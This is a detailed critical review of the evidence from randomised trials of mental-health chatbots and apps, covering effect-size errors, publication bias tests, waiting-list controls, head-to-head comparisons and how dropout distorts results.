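Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) ran what they believed was the first randomised trial of a text-based therapy chatbot, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*. They were from Stanford and Woebot Labs, which made the chatbot. They recruited 70 students who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety, and gave 34 of them Woebot for two weeks and the other 36 a link to an e-book about depression in college students.

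At the end, the average PHQ-9 score was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the e-book group, a reported effect size of 0.44. Anxiety did not differ significantly. The students knew which group they were in, and 31% of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The team estimated the missing scores statistically, assuming that dropout did not depend on how the missing students felt, and called for a longer and larger replication. Woebot's makers have since withdrawn the app, as *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* notes.

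In the meta-analysis by Huang and colleagues, the same trial has an effect of 3.30, which is implausible. Given how widely the students' initial scores varied, an effect that large would mean a gap of at least 17 PHQ-9 points between the groups, but the average student started at only about 14.

The likely cause is that standard errors were mistaken for standard deviations. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported standard errors of 0.71 and 0.81 beside the average scores. A standard error describes the uncertainty of an average and is much smaller than the standard deviation. Entering those two numbers as standard deviations reproduces the figure exactly. Dividing the difference of 2.53 points by a pooled value of 0.756 and applying the small-sample correction gives 3.30.

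This number affects much of the review. When Huang and colleagues left out the Woebot trial, I² fell from 87% to 60%. The trial also raises the average effect of 1.90 that they report for chatbots that gave strong, structured feedback. They had planned to exclude rule-based chatbots, but the 2017 version of Woebot followed the same decision tree for every student.

Their main result contains a second inconsistency. They report an overall effect of −0.46 (negative numbers mean fewer symptoms), with a confidence interval of −1.02 to 0.10 and a P value of .01. An interval that includes zero cannot go with a P value below .05 if both come from the same calculation. The interval implies a P value of about .10.

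The P value of .01 probably comes from a simpler test. Huang and colleagues calculated the interval with the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, which accounts for how much the trials' results differ and widens the interval when there are few trials. They rightly concluded that the overall effect was not statistically significant, though a reader who saw only the P value would conclude that it was.

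### Why small trials that get noticed report large effects

Trials as small as Woebot's are common. In the review by Sohn and colleagues, 12 of the 39 trials enrolled 70 people or fewer. Suppose many teams each compare 35 chatbot users with 35 controls, and the true effect is always 0.3. Even if every team works honestly, the statistically significant results will overestimate that effect.

The standard error of each estimate is about √(2 ÷ 35), or 0.24, so the teams' estimates scatter around the true effect of 0.3 with that standard deviation. To be statistically significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which is about 0.47. That is 0.7 standard deviations above the true effect, and about 24% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

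The power of such a trial, meaning its chance of detecting the effect, is therefore about 24%, so about three in four such trials will miss a real benefit. Only estimates above 0.47 are statistically significant, so every trial that detects the benefit overestimates it. On average, the top 24% of a normal distribution lies 1.29 standard deviations above its centre, so the significant estimates average 0.3 + 1.29 × 0.24, or about 0.6, which is twice the true effect.

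Journals do publish some trials without significant results, which reduces the bias. Zhang estimated that significant results were about 3.5 times as likely to appear in the review as weaker positive ones. If journals favoured significant results over all others by that ratio, the published trials in this example would average about 0.42, and a meta-analysis would report that figure.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues stated that 70 participants gave them 80% power to detect an effect of 0.4. A simple comparison of two groups totaling 70 people has about 39% power. Adjusting for baseline scores, as they did, raises the power, but to 80% only if baseline and follow-up scores correlate at about 0.8. For a true effect of 0.3, a simple comparison needs about 175 people per group, or 350 in total, to reach 80% power. Only five of the 39 trials enrolled that many.

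### What tests for publication bias can detect

A funnel plot shows each trial as a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise trials at the top. If chance is the only source of variation, the large trials cluster near the true effect and the small ones spread out evenly on both sides below them, forming an upside-down funnel. If small trials with disappointing results stayed unpublished, one lower corner of the funnel is empty.

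Egger's test replaces the visual judgement with a calculation:

1. Divide each trial's effect by its standard error.
2. Calculate its precision, which is 1 divided by the standard error.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the first number from the second.
4. Test whether the line crosses the vertical axis at a point other than zero.

To see why this works, suppose one trial has about 32 people per group and a standard error of 0.25, and another has 800 per group and a standard error of 0.05. Their precisions are 4 and 20. If the effect is 0.3 in both, dividing each effect by its standard error gives 1.2 and 6, and a line through the points starts at zero. If the effect is 0.6 in the small trial and 0.1 in the large one, the divided effects are 2.4 and 2, and the line starts at 2.5. The further the starting point is from zero, the more the effect depends on the size of the trial.

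For depression, Sohn and colleagues obtained a P value of .002, so chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided plot. For anxiety, the P value was .098. The test can give false positives with standardised effects such as Hedges' g, because the formula for their standard error includes the effect itself, which gives larger effects slightly larger standard errors. The team therefore ran a version of the test that removes this link, and it also found asymmetry for depression, though less strongly.

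SmarterArticles interprets this result as "meaning the null results are sitting in a drawer". That may be true, but Egger's test can't separate publication bias from other causes of a small-study effect. One possible cause here is a difference in who took part. The median clinical trial enrolled 64 people and the median nonclinical trial 209. If chatbots are more helpful to people with more symptoms, the small trials would report larger effects even if every study were published.

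Trim-and-fill, which Bell and colleagues applied to app trials, estimates how many of the most extreme trials on one side of the plot have no counterpart on the other. It removes those trials, calculates a new centre from the rest, and repeats the process until the estimate stops changing. It then puts the removed trials back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the opposite side, and recalculates the average.

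With the data of Huang and colleagues, the procedure added three trials and reduced the effect from 0.46 to 0.13, with an interval of −0.21 to 0.47. The most extreme trial in their data was the Woebot trial, at 3.30. One of the three added trials must be its mirror image, a trial in which a chatbot left its users about three standard deviations worse off than the controls. There is no reason to think that an unpublished trial like that exists. The procedure added it to balance the 3.30, which looks like a data-entry error.

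This is an extreme case of a general weakness in trim-and-fill, which assumes that the full set of trials would form a symmetrical funnel around one average. When true effects vary widely, an outlier may be a real success with an unusual group of users, but the method would still add a hypothetical failed trial to balance it. Wide variation can also hide asymmetry that publication bias did create, so a reassuring result from Egger's test is also hard to trust. Sohn and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both warn that high heterogeneity makes their results difficult to interpret.

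Zhang used a selection model, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and then reweights the trials. Zhang found clear signs of selection, yet the adjusted effect rose from 0.41 to 0.54. The new interval ran from 0.04 to 1.04, so there was too little data to tell whether the correction should raise or lower the estimate. These methods give good reason to suspect that the published averages are too high, but they can't establish the correct figure.

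### Where the 16% figure comes from

Critics of mental health chatbots also often say that only 16% of language-model chatbots have undergone rigorous clinical testing. SmarterArticles traced the figure to the opening of an April 2026 preprint, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, which took it from a review by Hua, Siddals and colleagues (2025) in World Psychiatry.

Hua and colleagues examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots published from 2020 to 2024. They sorted the studies by whether researchers had checked that the chatbot worked technically, that people would use it, or that symptoms improved. Of the studies of language-model chatbots, 16% had tested symptom improvement, and 77% were still in early validation. Across all 160 studies, which included older rule-based chatbots, 47% had tested symptom improvement.

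The 16% is therefore a share of published studies, not of chatbots. If researchers published four papers on one chatbot's usability and a fifth on its effect on symptoms, only 20% of the studies would have tested efficacy, even though the only chatbot had been tested for it. The share of chatbots tested could also be lower than 16%, because the review leaves out commercial products that no researcher has studied. SmarterArticles argues that the share of tested products is almost certainly lower. That is plausible, because few of the apps on sale have been tested in a trial, but the review did not count products.

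A low share is also expected for a new technology, because researchers normally check that a system works before they run a trial with patients. The count ended in 2024, when language models had only recently become common in this research. The review that Yesil summarises had 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots by late 2026, so a lack of trials is no longer the main problem, but only two of the 20 were at low risk of bias.

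## The Therabot trial and later trials with tougher comparisons

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth College have been developing the generative chatbot Therabot since 2019. In March 2025 they published a randomised trial of it in NEJM AI, which Dartmouth calls the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. The headline result was a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, and the comparison group was on a waiting list. Other teams have since compared AI products with ChatGPT, a workbook, an online course and group therapy, and found that the products had little or no advantage in treating depression.

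### Who took part, and what they received

The team recruited 210 adults through a national campaign of Meta ads, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, says the participants had a diagnosis. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) says they reported clinically significant symptoms themselves, which is less certain than a diagnosis. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that 142 of the 210 had major depression, 116 had generalised anxiety and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many people therefore had more than one of these problems.

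The researchers randomly gave 106 people access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. The app prompted its users to talk every day for the first four weeks, and they kept access without prompts for another four. The average user sent 260 messages and spent just over six hours with the chatbot. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health says this use took place over four weeks, but the most active person used Therabot on 60 days, so the figures must cover the whole trial. Over eight weeks, the average user spent about 46 minutes a week with Therabot.

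Staff read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by trained staff, and it can't show what would happen to the same users without that supervision. When the results came out, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

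The trial was otherwise well run. Only seven people withdrew in eight weeks, which is rare for a digital product, and the researchers planned equal contact with both groups where possible. About 27% of participants were also receiving other treatment. Random assignment should have spread them evenly across the groups, but their other treatment may explain some of the improvement in both.

### What is left of the 51%

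Besides the 51% for depression, Dartmouth reports a 31% reduction in anxiety symptoms and a 19% reduction in concerns about weight and body image. All three percentages compare Therabot's users at the end with the same users at the start, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. The waiting-list group shows how large that improvement was.

| Time since the start | Fall in PHQ-9, Therabot | Fall in PHQ-9, waiting list | Difference |
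|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Dartmouth's graphic labels the reductions as eight-week results. If 7.93 points is 51% of the starting score, the average user started at about 15.5, just inside the moderately severe band. If the waiting-list group started at the same score, its fall of 4.22 points is a 27% reduction. The difference is 24 percentage points, slightly less than half of the headline 51%. At four weeks, the same calculation gives reductions of 39% for Therabot and 17% for the waiting list, a difference of 22 percentage points.

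A difference of 3.5 points is still large for this field. The standard deviation of the changes was about 6.1 points, so the effect size is roughly 0.58, compared with the 0.31 that Sohn and colleagues found across chatbot trials. If the 142 people with depression were split evenly between the groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 5.5 points. The effect sizes for anxiety and weight concerns at four weeks were 0.84 and 0.82, but their intervals were also wide, with the one for weight concerns running from 0.26 to 1.37.

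Heinz and colleagues note that a fall of five points or more on the PHQ-9 is clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than five points within four weeks. But people on the waiting list, without the chatbot, also improved by an average of 4.22 points by the eighth week.

*Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of AI-delivered therapy for social anxiety, shows how much improvement from the start of a trial can differ from improvement relative to a control group. It divided 102 adults between a psychodynamic programme, a CBT programme and a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved by 0.79 standard deviations with the psychodynamic programme, 0.72 with CBT and 0.54 on the waiting list. Neither programme was significantly better than the waiting list at that point, but a month later the psychodynamic programme was.

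Jacobson said that Therabot's results were comparable to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy with an outpatient provider. The trial had no therapy group, so this is a comparison with patients in other studies, who may have started with different symptoms and would also have improved somewhat without treatment. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist, but this rating describes how the chatbot felt to use and doesn't show that the treatment worked as well. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health recommends that future studies include an active control and the same amount of in-person therapy.

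Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), which reports that Jacobson was a finalist for an international research prize, repeats the 51% figure despite these qualifications. It mentions the control group but doesn't say how much that group improved. Heinz and Jacobson have since founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use, and further trials in clinical settings are finishing or about to begin.

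In a digest for doctors, Cheng (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, also gave the trial's evidence the top grade, "1 (Excellent)", while noting that the controls were on a waiting list. The grade probably reflects the type of study, because randomised trials rank near the top of most scales of evidence. Under GRADE, reviewers would probably lower the certainty of the evidence by one level because unblinded participants rated themselves and by another because the estimate is imprecise. The certainty would then be low, so one could say only that Therabot "may" reduce depressive symptoms.

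### How a waiting list can enlarge an effect

People on a waiting list don't get the hope and attention that come with any programme. Therabot contacted its users every day for a month, and the researchers could not give the waiting list anything similar, however carefully they planned their own contact with participants.

Someone on a waitlist who expects free treatment in eight weeks also has a reason to put off calling a therapist or trying another app. The control group may then improve less than it would have if nobody had offered it anything, which makes the product look more effective.

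The pooled results of the app trials fit this account, but they compare types of control group across different trials. A single trial with both an untreated group and an active control is a fairer test.

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, ran such a trial with 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. One group of 44 used ChatMind, a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small practical steps, and was asked to complete nine sessions in three weeks. A second group of 60 had nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires. The researchers told them not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the trial and gave everyone access to ChatMind afterwards, so this group was effectively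 a waiting list.

ChatMind's users improved by 2.67 points more on the PHQ-9 than people who only filled in questionnaires, and ChatGPT's users improved by 2.47 points more. The two chatbots differed by 0.19 points. ChatMind's effect size on the same questionnaire is therefore 0.47 or 0.03, depending on the comparison group. About a quarter of its lead over the untreated group came from that group's scores worsening by 0.64 points. A change that small could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if waiting discourages people.

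ChatGPT is not a placebo, and talking to it may help people. Hope and attention may also have helped both groups equally. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, the improvement did not come from ChatMind's therapeutic design. A general chatbot might also have produced much of Therabot's 3.5-point lead over its waiting list. Subtracting ChatGPT's 2.5 points from that lead would not show how much, because Therabot's users had more severe symptoms and used it for longer.

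The trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good. The interval for the difference between them runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. The team planned a sample large enough to detect an effect size of 1.24, which is larger than almost any treatment for depression achieves. Detecting an effect size of 0.2 between two chatbots would take about 390 people in each group.

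Many participants also dropped out. The paper's text says that 64% of the ChatMind group, 60% of the ChatGPT group and 65% of the untreated group completed the final survey, but a table in the paper gives dropout rates of 66%, 47% and 44%. The team's test for uneven dropout matches the table, in which ChatMind lost the most people. If the people who left the ChatMind group were those it had not helped, its measured lead over the untreated group is too large.

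There is also evidence against a strong waiting-list effect. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between types of control group in chatbot trials, though few of those trials used a demanding one. Therabot's waiting list improved by 2.63 points in four weeks, which gives little sign that waiting kept people unwell. In another trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, young adults received CBT from an AI or a peer counsellor, and neither group did significantly better than people who received nothing. An untreated control group therefore doesn't guarantee a favourable result. It probably enlarges the average effect, but nobody can say by how much in a particular trial.

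### The same therapy with and without AI

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested Limbic Care, an app from the company Limbic, which employs members of the research team. The team recruited 540 American adults with raised symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, 322 of them had the app and 218 had a digital workbook that taught the same CBT course, so the difference between the groups is what the AI contributed. The app's chatbot led users through the exercises in conversation, offered emotional support, and suggested exercises to suit the problem a user described.

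App users opened their material 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long with it, about an hour over six weeks compared with about a quarter of an hour. Depression scores fell by about three points in both groups, and anxiety also improved at a similar rate. The team had predicted that the app would reduce symptoms more.

This result is much more informative than the tie between ChatMind and ChatGPT. With 322 people in one group and 209 in the other (the team excluded nine workbook users), the margin of error is just under 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. An advantage as large as Therabot's lead over its waiting list would have been hard to miss. But nobody in the trial went without treatment, so it cannot show whether the app and the workbook both worked. The researchers selected people with raised scores, so some of the three-point fall is probably regression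 to the mean.

The paper highlights a more favourable finding. People who used the app's guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then recommends an exercise, had a greater reduction in anxiety. But the researchers did not assign anyone to those sessions, and users who chose them may have been more motivated or already feeling better. The paper rightly presents the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

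The paper also describes the trial as preregistered, but it gives dates showing that participants entered on 5 June 2024 and the trial was registered on 10 June. The five-day delay matters little in a six-week trial with a disappointing main result, because there is no sign that anyone changed the plan to get a better one. It would matter more if the app had done slightly better than the comparison.

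A larger Japanese trial went further by concealing from participants whether they had the AI. Sekizawa and colleagues recruited 1,187 adults with at least mild depressive symptoms and published the results in 2026 as *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*. Two groups took the same six-week internet course in CBT, with videos and an exercise in questioning negative thoughts. In the AI version, an animated character responded with sympathy or advice to what the user had written. In the other, the character kept a neutral face and made noises such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that the course used the latest technology. A third group was on a waiting list.

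The neutral character worked much like a sham, because both groups had the same reason to expect a benefit. After seven weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 7.90 with AI feedback and 7.75 without it. Based on the published intervals, the feedback's true effect is probably between a benefit of 0.4 points and a harm of 0.7 points. Neither version was significantly better than the waiting list, which averaged 8.28.

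An earlier trial of this course, with 60 people per group, had found an effect of 0.65 against a waiting list. In the new trial, with almost 400 per group and again a waiting list, the largest effect of either version was 0.13. The drop may be partly because participants started with an average PHQ-9 score of only 8.7, which left little room to improve, and only about half did an exercise even in the first week. But selective attention to lucky results would also produce large effects in small trials that almost disappear in large ones.

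The feedback did keep people using the course. By the sixth week, slightly more than 40% of the AI group still did the weekly exercise, compared with about 30% of the other group. So and colleagues credit the sympathetic messages, because users who received one in the first week had ten times the odds of continuing. This comparison is weak because the program sent these messages only in response to an exercise. People who did no exercise in the first week could not receive a message, and they were also less likely to do later exercises.

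Among people who completed at least three sessions, So and colleagues found some benefits over the waiting list. Three months after the course, the share with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more was 15 percentage points lower in the AI group than in the waiting-list group. But this analysis kept only 38% of the AI group and compared them with 80% of the waiting list, who had no sessions to complete. Selecting the most persistent users from only one group undoes the random assignment. The result was also only just statistically significant, and the team had not corrected for the number of tests it ran.

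The Japanese system is much older than its publication date suggests. The trial's ethics approval number, 20150807, points to 2015, and the developers trained the system on 28,718 records from earlier users of the course. The trial is good evidence that scripted-sounding sympathy does not treat depression, but we can infer little from it about current language models, which can respond to what a person means. The Limbic trial did use language models, and people again used the AI version more without recovering faster.

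### A chatbot against group therapy

The best result for a chatbot in a large trial comes from Israel. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues studied 995 university students with psychological distress (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, JAMA Network Open, 2026). For 12 weeks, 336 students used Kai, a chatbot that works through ordinary messaging apps, and 331 had group therapy. The other 328 were on a waiting list. Licensed psychologists led the groups in weekly 90-minute sessions and taught coping skills similar to Kai's, according to Dolan (*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, 2026).

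Kai's users finished 2.15 points better than the waiting-list group on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, and 1.99 points better on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The confidence intervals were narrow, at 1.65 to 2.65 for anxiety and 1.35 to 2.63 for depression. Both effects are roughly 0.4 standard deviations of the students' scores. Differences of that size are unlikely to be due to chance in a trial this large.

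Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. That margin is almost identical to its lead over the waiting list, so group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. When a trial includes both an established treatment and an untreated group, researchers can check whether the established treatment worked. If it didn't, beating it proves little more than beating the waiting list. The therapy may have suited these students badly, or many may have missed sessions. Shoshani suggested that a weekly group was not enough for some people during a long period of national stress, and she warned against describing the AI as better than therapy.

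HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that Kai and group therapy did not differ on depression after statistical adjustment. It also reports that, among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% no longer had them after using Kai, compared with 14.4% after group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. The gap of 48 percentage points between Kai and the waiting list is much larger than an average difference of two points would suggest. Both can be right if the most anxious students received most of the benefit. The 9.8% figure is also low, since many anxious people would normally improve somewhat over three months.

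Participants knew which group they were in and rated themselves, so hope may account for part of Kai's advantage. Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ between the three groups, which is some evidence that hope does not account for all of it. If Kai's users had simply given rosier answers, they would probably have reported improvement in those symptoms too. This evidence is not decisive, because the students may not have expected a general chatbot to help with trauma.

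Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot. The public records of the trial also differ in places. Another paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, appears to analyse the same trial but reports 977 randomised students instead of 995. Only 64% of them completed the assessment three months after the programme, so the claim that the benefits lasted is based on only part of the sample. An ISRCTN registry entry that seems to describe the trial is not marked as prospectively registered. It lists traditional face-to-face therapy at the university's counselling service as the comparison and does not mention groups. An independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result, although none of this shows that it is wrong.

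Kai's users also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. This is a problem if they still needed treatment but not if they had recovered, and we can't tell which was the case from the trial's average scores.

In the table, a positive number means the AI product reduced depression more than the comparison did. The figures are for the end of the main treatment period, and those marked "about" are calculated from published averages.

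| AI product | Comparison | People compared | Advantage in PHQ-9 points (95% confidence interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 142 | 3.5 (about 1.5 to 5.5) | Favours the chatbot |
| Kai | Waiting list | 664 | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) | Favours the chatbot |
| ChatMind | Questionnaires only | 87 | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.7) | Favours the chatbot |
| Course with AI feedback | Waiting list | 790 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.0) | No clear benefit |
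| Course with AI feedback | Same course without AI | 793 | About −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.4) | No added benefit |
| Limbic Care | Workbook with the same content | 531 | Close to zero | No added benefit |
| Kai | Group therapy | 667 | No significant difference | Tie with a therapy that may not have worked |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 104 | 0.2 (−2.2 to 2.6) | Too small to tell |

All three chatbots did better than no treatment, but none of the AI products was shown to reduce depression more than an alternative that people could use. The upper rows matter most for a person with no other help, and the lower rows for someone choosing between a specialised therapy chatbot and a free workbook or general assistant. The results in the lower rows give no reason to pay more for the chatbot unless it is the only option that person would keep using.

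### Trials that were too small to tell

Several other trials found no significant difference but could not rule out a useful effect. In the social anxiety trial, which had only about 34 people per group, the psychodynamic programme was 0.43 standard deviations better than waiting after four weeks, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.9. It would be wrong to call this a failure, and equally wrong to report the 0.79 improvement within the treated group as the programme's effect.

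In the trial that compared an AI with peer counsellors, the counsellors' clients did not improve significantly more than the untreated group when the researchers counted everyone they had assigned. When they counted only people who finished, the difference was significant (P = .009). According to the paper, the change was due to three dropouts. A result that depends on three people is not a sound basis for recommending counsellors over the AI, or for dismissing either.

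*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* studied the chatbot Wysa among people waiting for mental health care in Britain's National Health Service, which is close to the use developers most often propose for such products. The analysis included only 46 people. Anxiety fell by 2.32 points on the GAD-7 with Wysa and by 3.71 points in the control group. The interval for the difference runs from 1.2 points in Wysa's favour to 3.8 points against it, so Wysa may have helped these patients a little, made no difference, or left them considerably worse off than waiting without it.

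## How quickly people stop using mental health apps

Outside trials, most people who install a mental health app soon stop opening it. People in trials have agreed to be studied, and many of them use the product for weeks. An app can do little for someone who has stopped using it, so its benefit to the public is probably smaller than its benefit in a trial. The effect measured in a trial can also be wrong when participants drop out.

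### Use outside trials

The best-known figures come from *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019), which examined 93 Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional wellbeing. Each app had at least 10,000 installs, was free to install and worked without a therapist. The usage data covered August 2017 to July 2018 and came from SimilarWeb, which collects anonymous records of app use, partly from people who have agreed to share them.

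SimilarWeb had retention data for 59 of the apps. For the median app, 69.4% of the people who opened it on the day they installed it opened it again the next day. That share fell to 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30.

These percentages count people who opened the app on that day, so they understate how many had not yet given up. If everyone who kept an app opened it once a week, 3.3% on day 30 would mean that about 23% were still using it. Developers' figures are often higher. The makers of PTSD Coach reported that 41.6% of users were still active after one month and 19.4% after six. Installing a free app takes only a few seconds, so many people who left may never have seriously intended to use it.

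The figures are old and predate chatbots built on large language models, but researchers still rely on them. *Posttraumatic Symptoms as Predictors of Engagement With a Mobile App*, published in May 2026, cites the 3.9% figure as evidence that low use is a significant problem.

*Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) covers 5,082 paying American users of Mental, an app marketed mainly to men, between October 2024 and March 2026. The app's generative chatbot offers conversations of about 8, 15 or 30 minutes. Of these users, 30.6% had only one session and 25.0% had ten or more. The median was three sessions, while a few very heavy users raised the average to 11.8.

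The paper also highlights a "session-to-session return rate" of 92.6%, which is the share of sessions that were followed by another session. This rate can be high even if many people quit early, because someone with 100 sessions adds 99 returns, while someone who quits after the first adds a single failure to return. The share of people who came back after their first session was 69.4%.

Mental's users may well stay with the app longer than users of older apps, but the two studies can't show it. McAlister and colleagues counted sessions instead of days, and they left out the 65% of American users who had not paid. Their firm did the analysis for the company behind the app. Evidence on other generative chatbots is thin. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026), a November study of the chatbot Clare, still describes the evidence on sustained engagement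 as limited.

### Use and dropout inside trials

Liu, Torous and colleagues pooled 79 trials of apps for depression and anxiety in a meta-analysis that JAMA Psychiatry published online in November 2025. According to Psychiatric News' *Smartphone Apps for Anxiety, Depression Show High Uptake, Moderate Adherence* (2025), 92% of participants opened the app at least once and 62% completed the minimum their trial required. Only a quarter of the trials reported the completion rate, and trials with poor completion may have been less likely to report it.

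Accounts of the paper differ on how many people missed the final assessment. Psychiatric News reports 19%, while Scimex's *Only 2/3 of people actually use the apps they activate* reports 28.4%. The higher figure may include a correction for publication bias, as earlier reviews of attrition did. In the 169 app trials that Kraiss and colleagues analysed, 28.0% of people in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups dropped out.

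A similar share of participants drop out of chatbot trials. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 trials and found that 22% of chatbot users left before the final assessment. The share was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026), a review of 29 trials, also found average attrition of 22%. Participants used the chatbots on about 13 days in four weeks. The share who completed the programme ranged from 2.8% to 94%, so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

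The roughly 25-fold gap between the 80% or so of people who stay in a trial and the 3.3% who open an app on day 30 overstates how much more people use apps in trials. The trial figure counts people who filled in a questionnaire, and some of them had stopped using the app weeks earlier. *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement* (Baumel, Edan and Kane, 2019) made a fairer comparison, using the same measures, such as daily minutes of use, for seven apps and three web programmes that had both published studies and independent usage data. Use was just over four times as high in studies that recruited participants as among the public.

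Several features of a trial could explain this difference. Volunteers must answer an advertisement, give consent and complete a first set of questionnaires, which screens out people with only a passing interest. Staff contact them, and regular assessments remind them of the app. Many trials also pay participants or send reminders. Therabot's users, for example, got daily prompts for four weeks. Jabir and colleagues cite evidence that both payments and reminders go with lower dropout in app trials. The fourfold difference probably understates their effect, because Baumel, Edan and Kane excluded studies that paid people to use the program or had staff remind them to use it.

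Recruitment makes less difference when the participants are ordinary patients. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, the study of people waiting for mental health care in Britain, 12 of the 30 people offered the chatbot Wysa never used it.

Losing a fifth of participants is not unusual in mental health research. Liu and colleagues, quoted in HCPLive (2025), compare it with dropout of about 17% in trials of face-to-face therapy and 15% to 30% in drug trials. Dropout can distort the results of app trials just as it can in those trials.

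### How dropout can create an effect

Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone in their randomly assigned groups, including people who never opened the app. Completer analysis compares only those who finished, and leaving out the rest undoes the random assignment.

Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to an app and 100 to a control group. In each group, 60 people improve by 4 points on the PHQ-9 and 40 do not improve. The average improvement is 2.4 points in both groups, so the app has no effect.

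Now suppose that the 40 app users who did not improve become discouraged and leave, while everyone in the control group stays. The remaining app users improved by an average of 4.0 points, compared with 2.4 in the control group. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference of 1.6 is an effect of 0.32. That is slightly larger than the effect of 0.28 for real apps in the meta-analysis of 176 trials.

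The result of a completer analysis depends on who leaves as well as how many. The table shows what that result would be for the same useless app in five cases.

| Who leaves the app group | Who leaves the control group | Average improvement, app | Average improvement, control | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 40 who did not improve | Nobody | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.32 |
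| 40 who did not improve | 40 who did not improve | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 40 who improved | Nobody | 1.3 | 2.4 | −0.21 |
| 28 who did not improve | 24 people at random | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.19 |

The last row uses roughly the average dropout rates from Kraiss and colleagues, which differ by only four percentage points between the two groups. The useless app still seems to have an effect of 0.19 because people left the groups for different reasons, so similar dropout rates don't guarantee a fair comparison. In a trial with a waiting list, for example, app users may leave because the app isn't helping, while people on the waiting list have no app to be disappointed by and expect to get one if they stay.

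Real trials sometimes come close to the more extreme case. In a one-week test reported in *A Gamified Mobile App That Helps People Develop the Metacognitive Skills*, 41 of 100 people dropped out of the app group and 17 of 100 dropped out of the control group. The researchers thought one main reason was that the app demanded more time and effort. On average the imbalance is much smaller. In the shorter trials that Jabir and colleagues pooled, the odds of dropping out were 1.22 times as high with a chatbot as in the control group, which corresponds to dropout rates of about 18% and 15%. In the longer trials, the odds were 1.33 times as high, which corresponds to about 27% and 21%.

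Completer analysis, which excludes people who drop out, remains common. In the review of CBT chatbots, 16 trials used it and 13 used intention-to-treat, so the review's pooled effect on depression, 0.55, is based partly on results that leave out dropouts. Among the app trials that Kraiss and colleagues assessed, 67% followed intention-to-treat principles, but only 47% were at low risk of bias from dropout.

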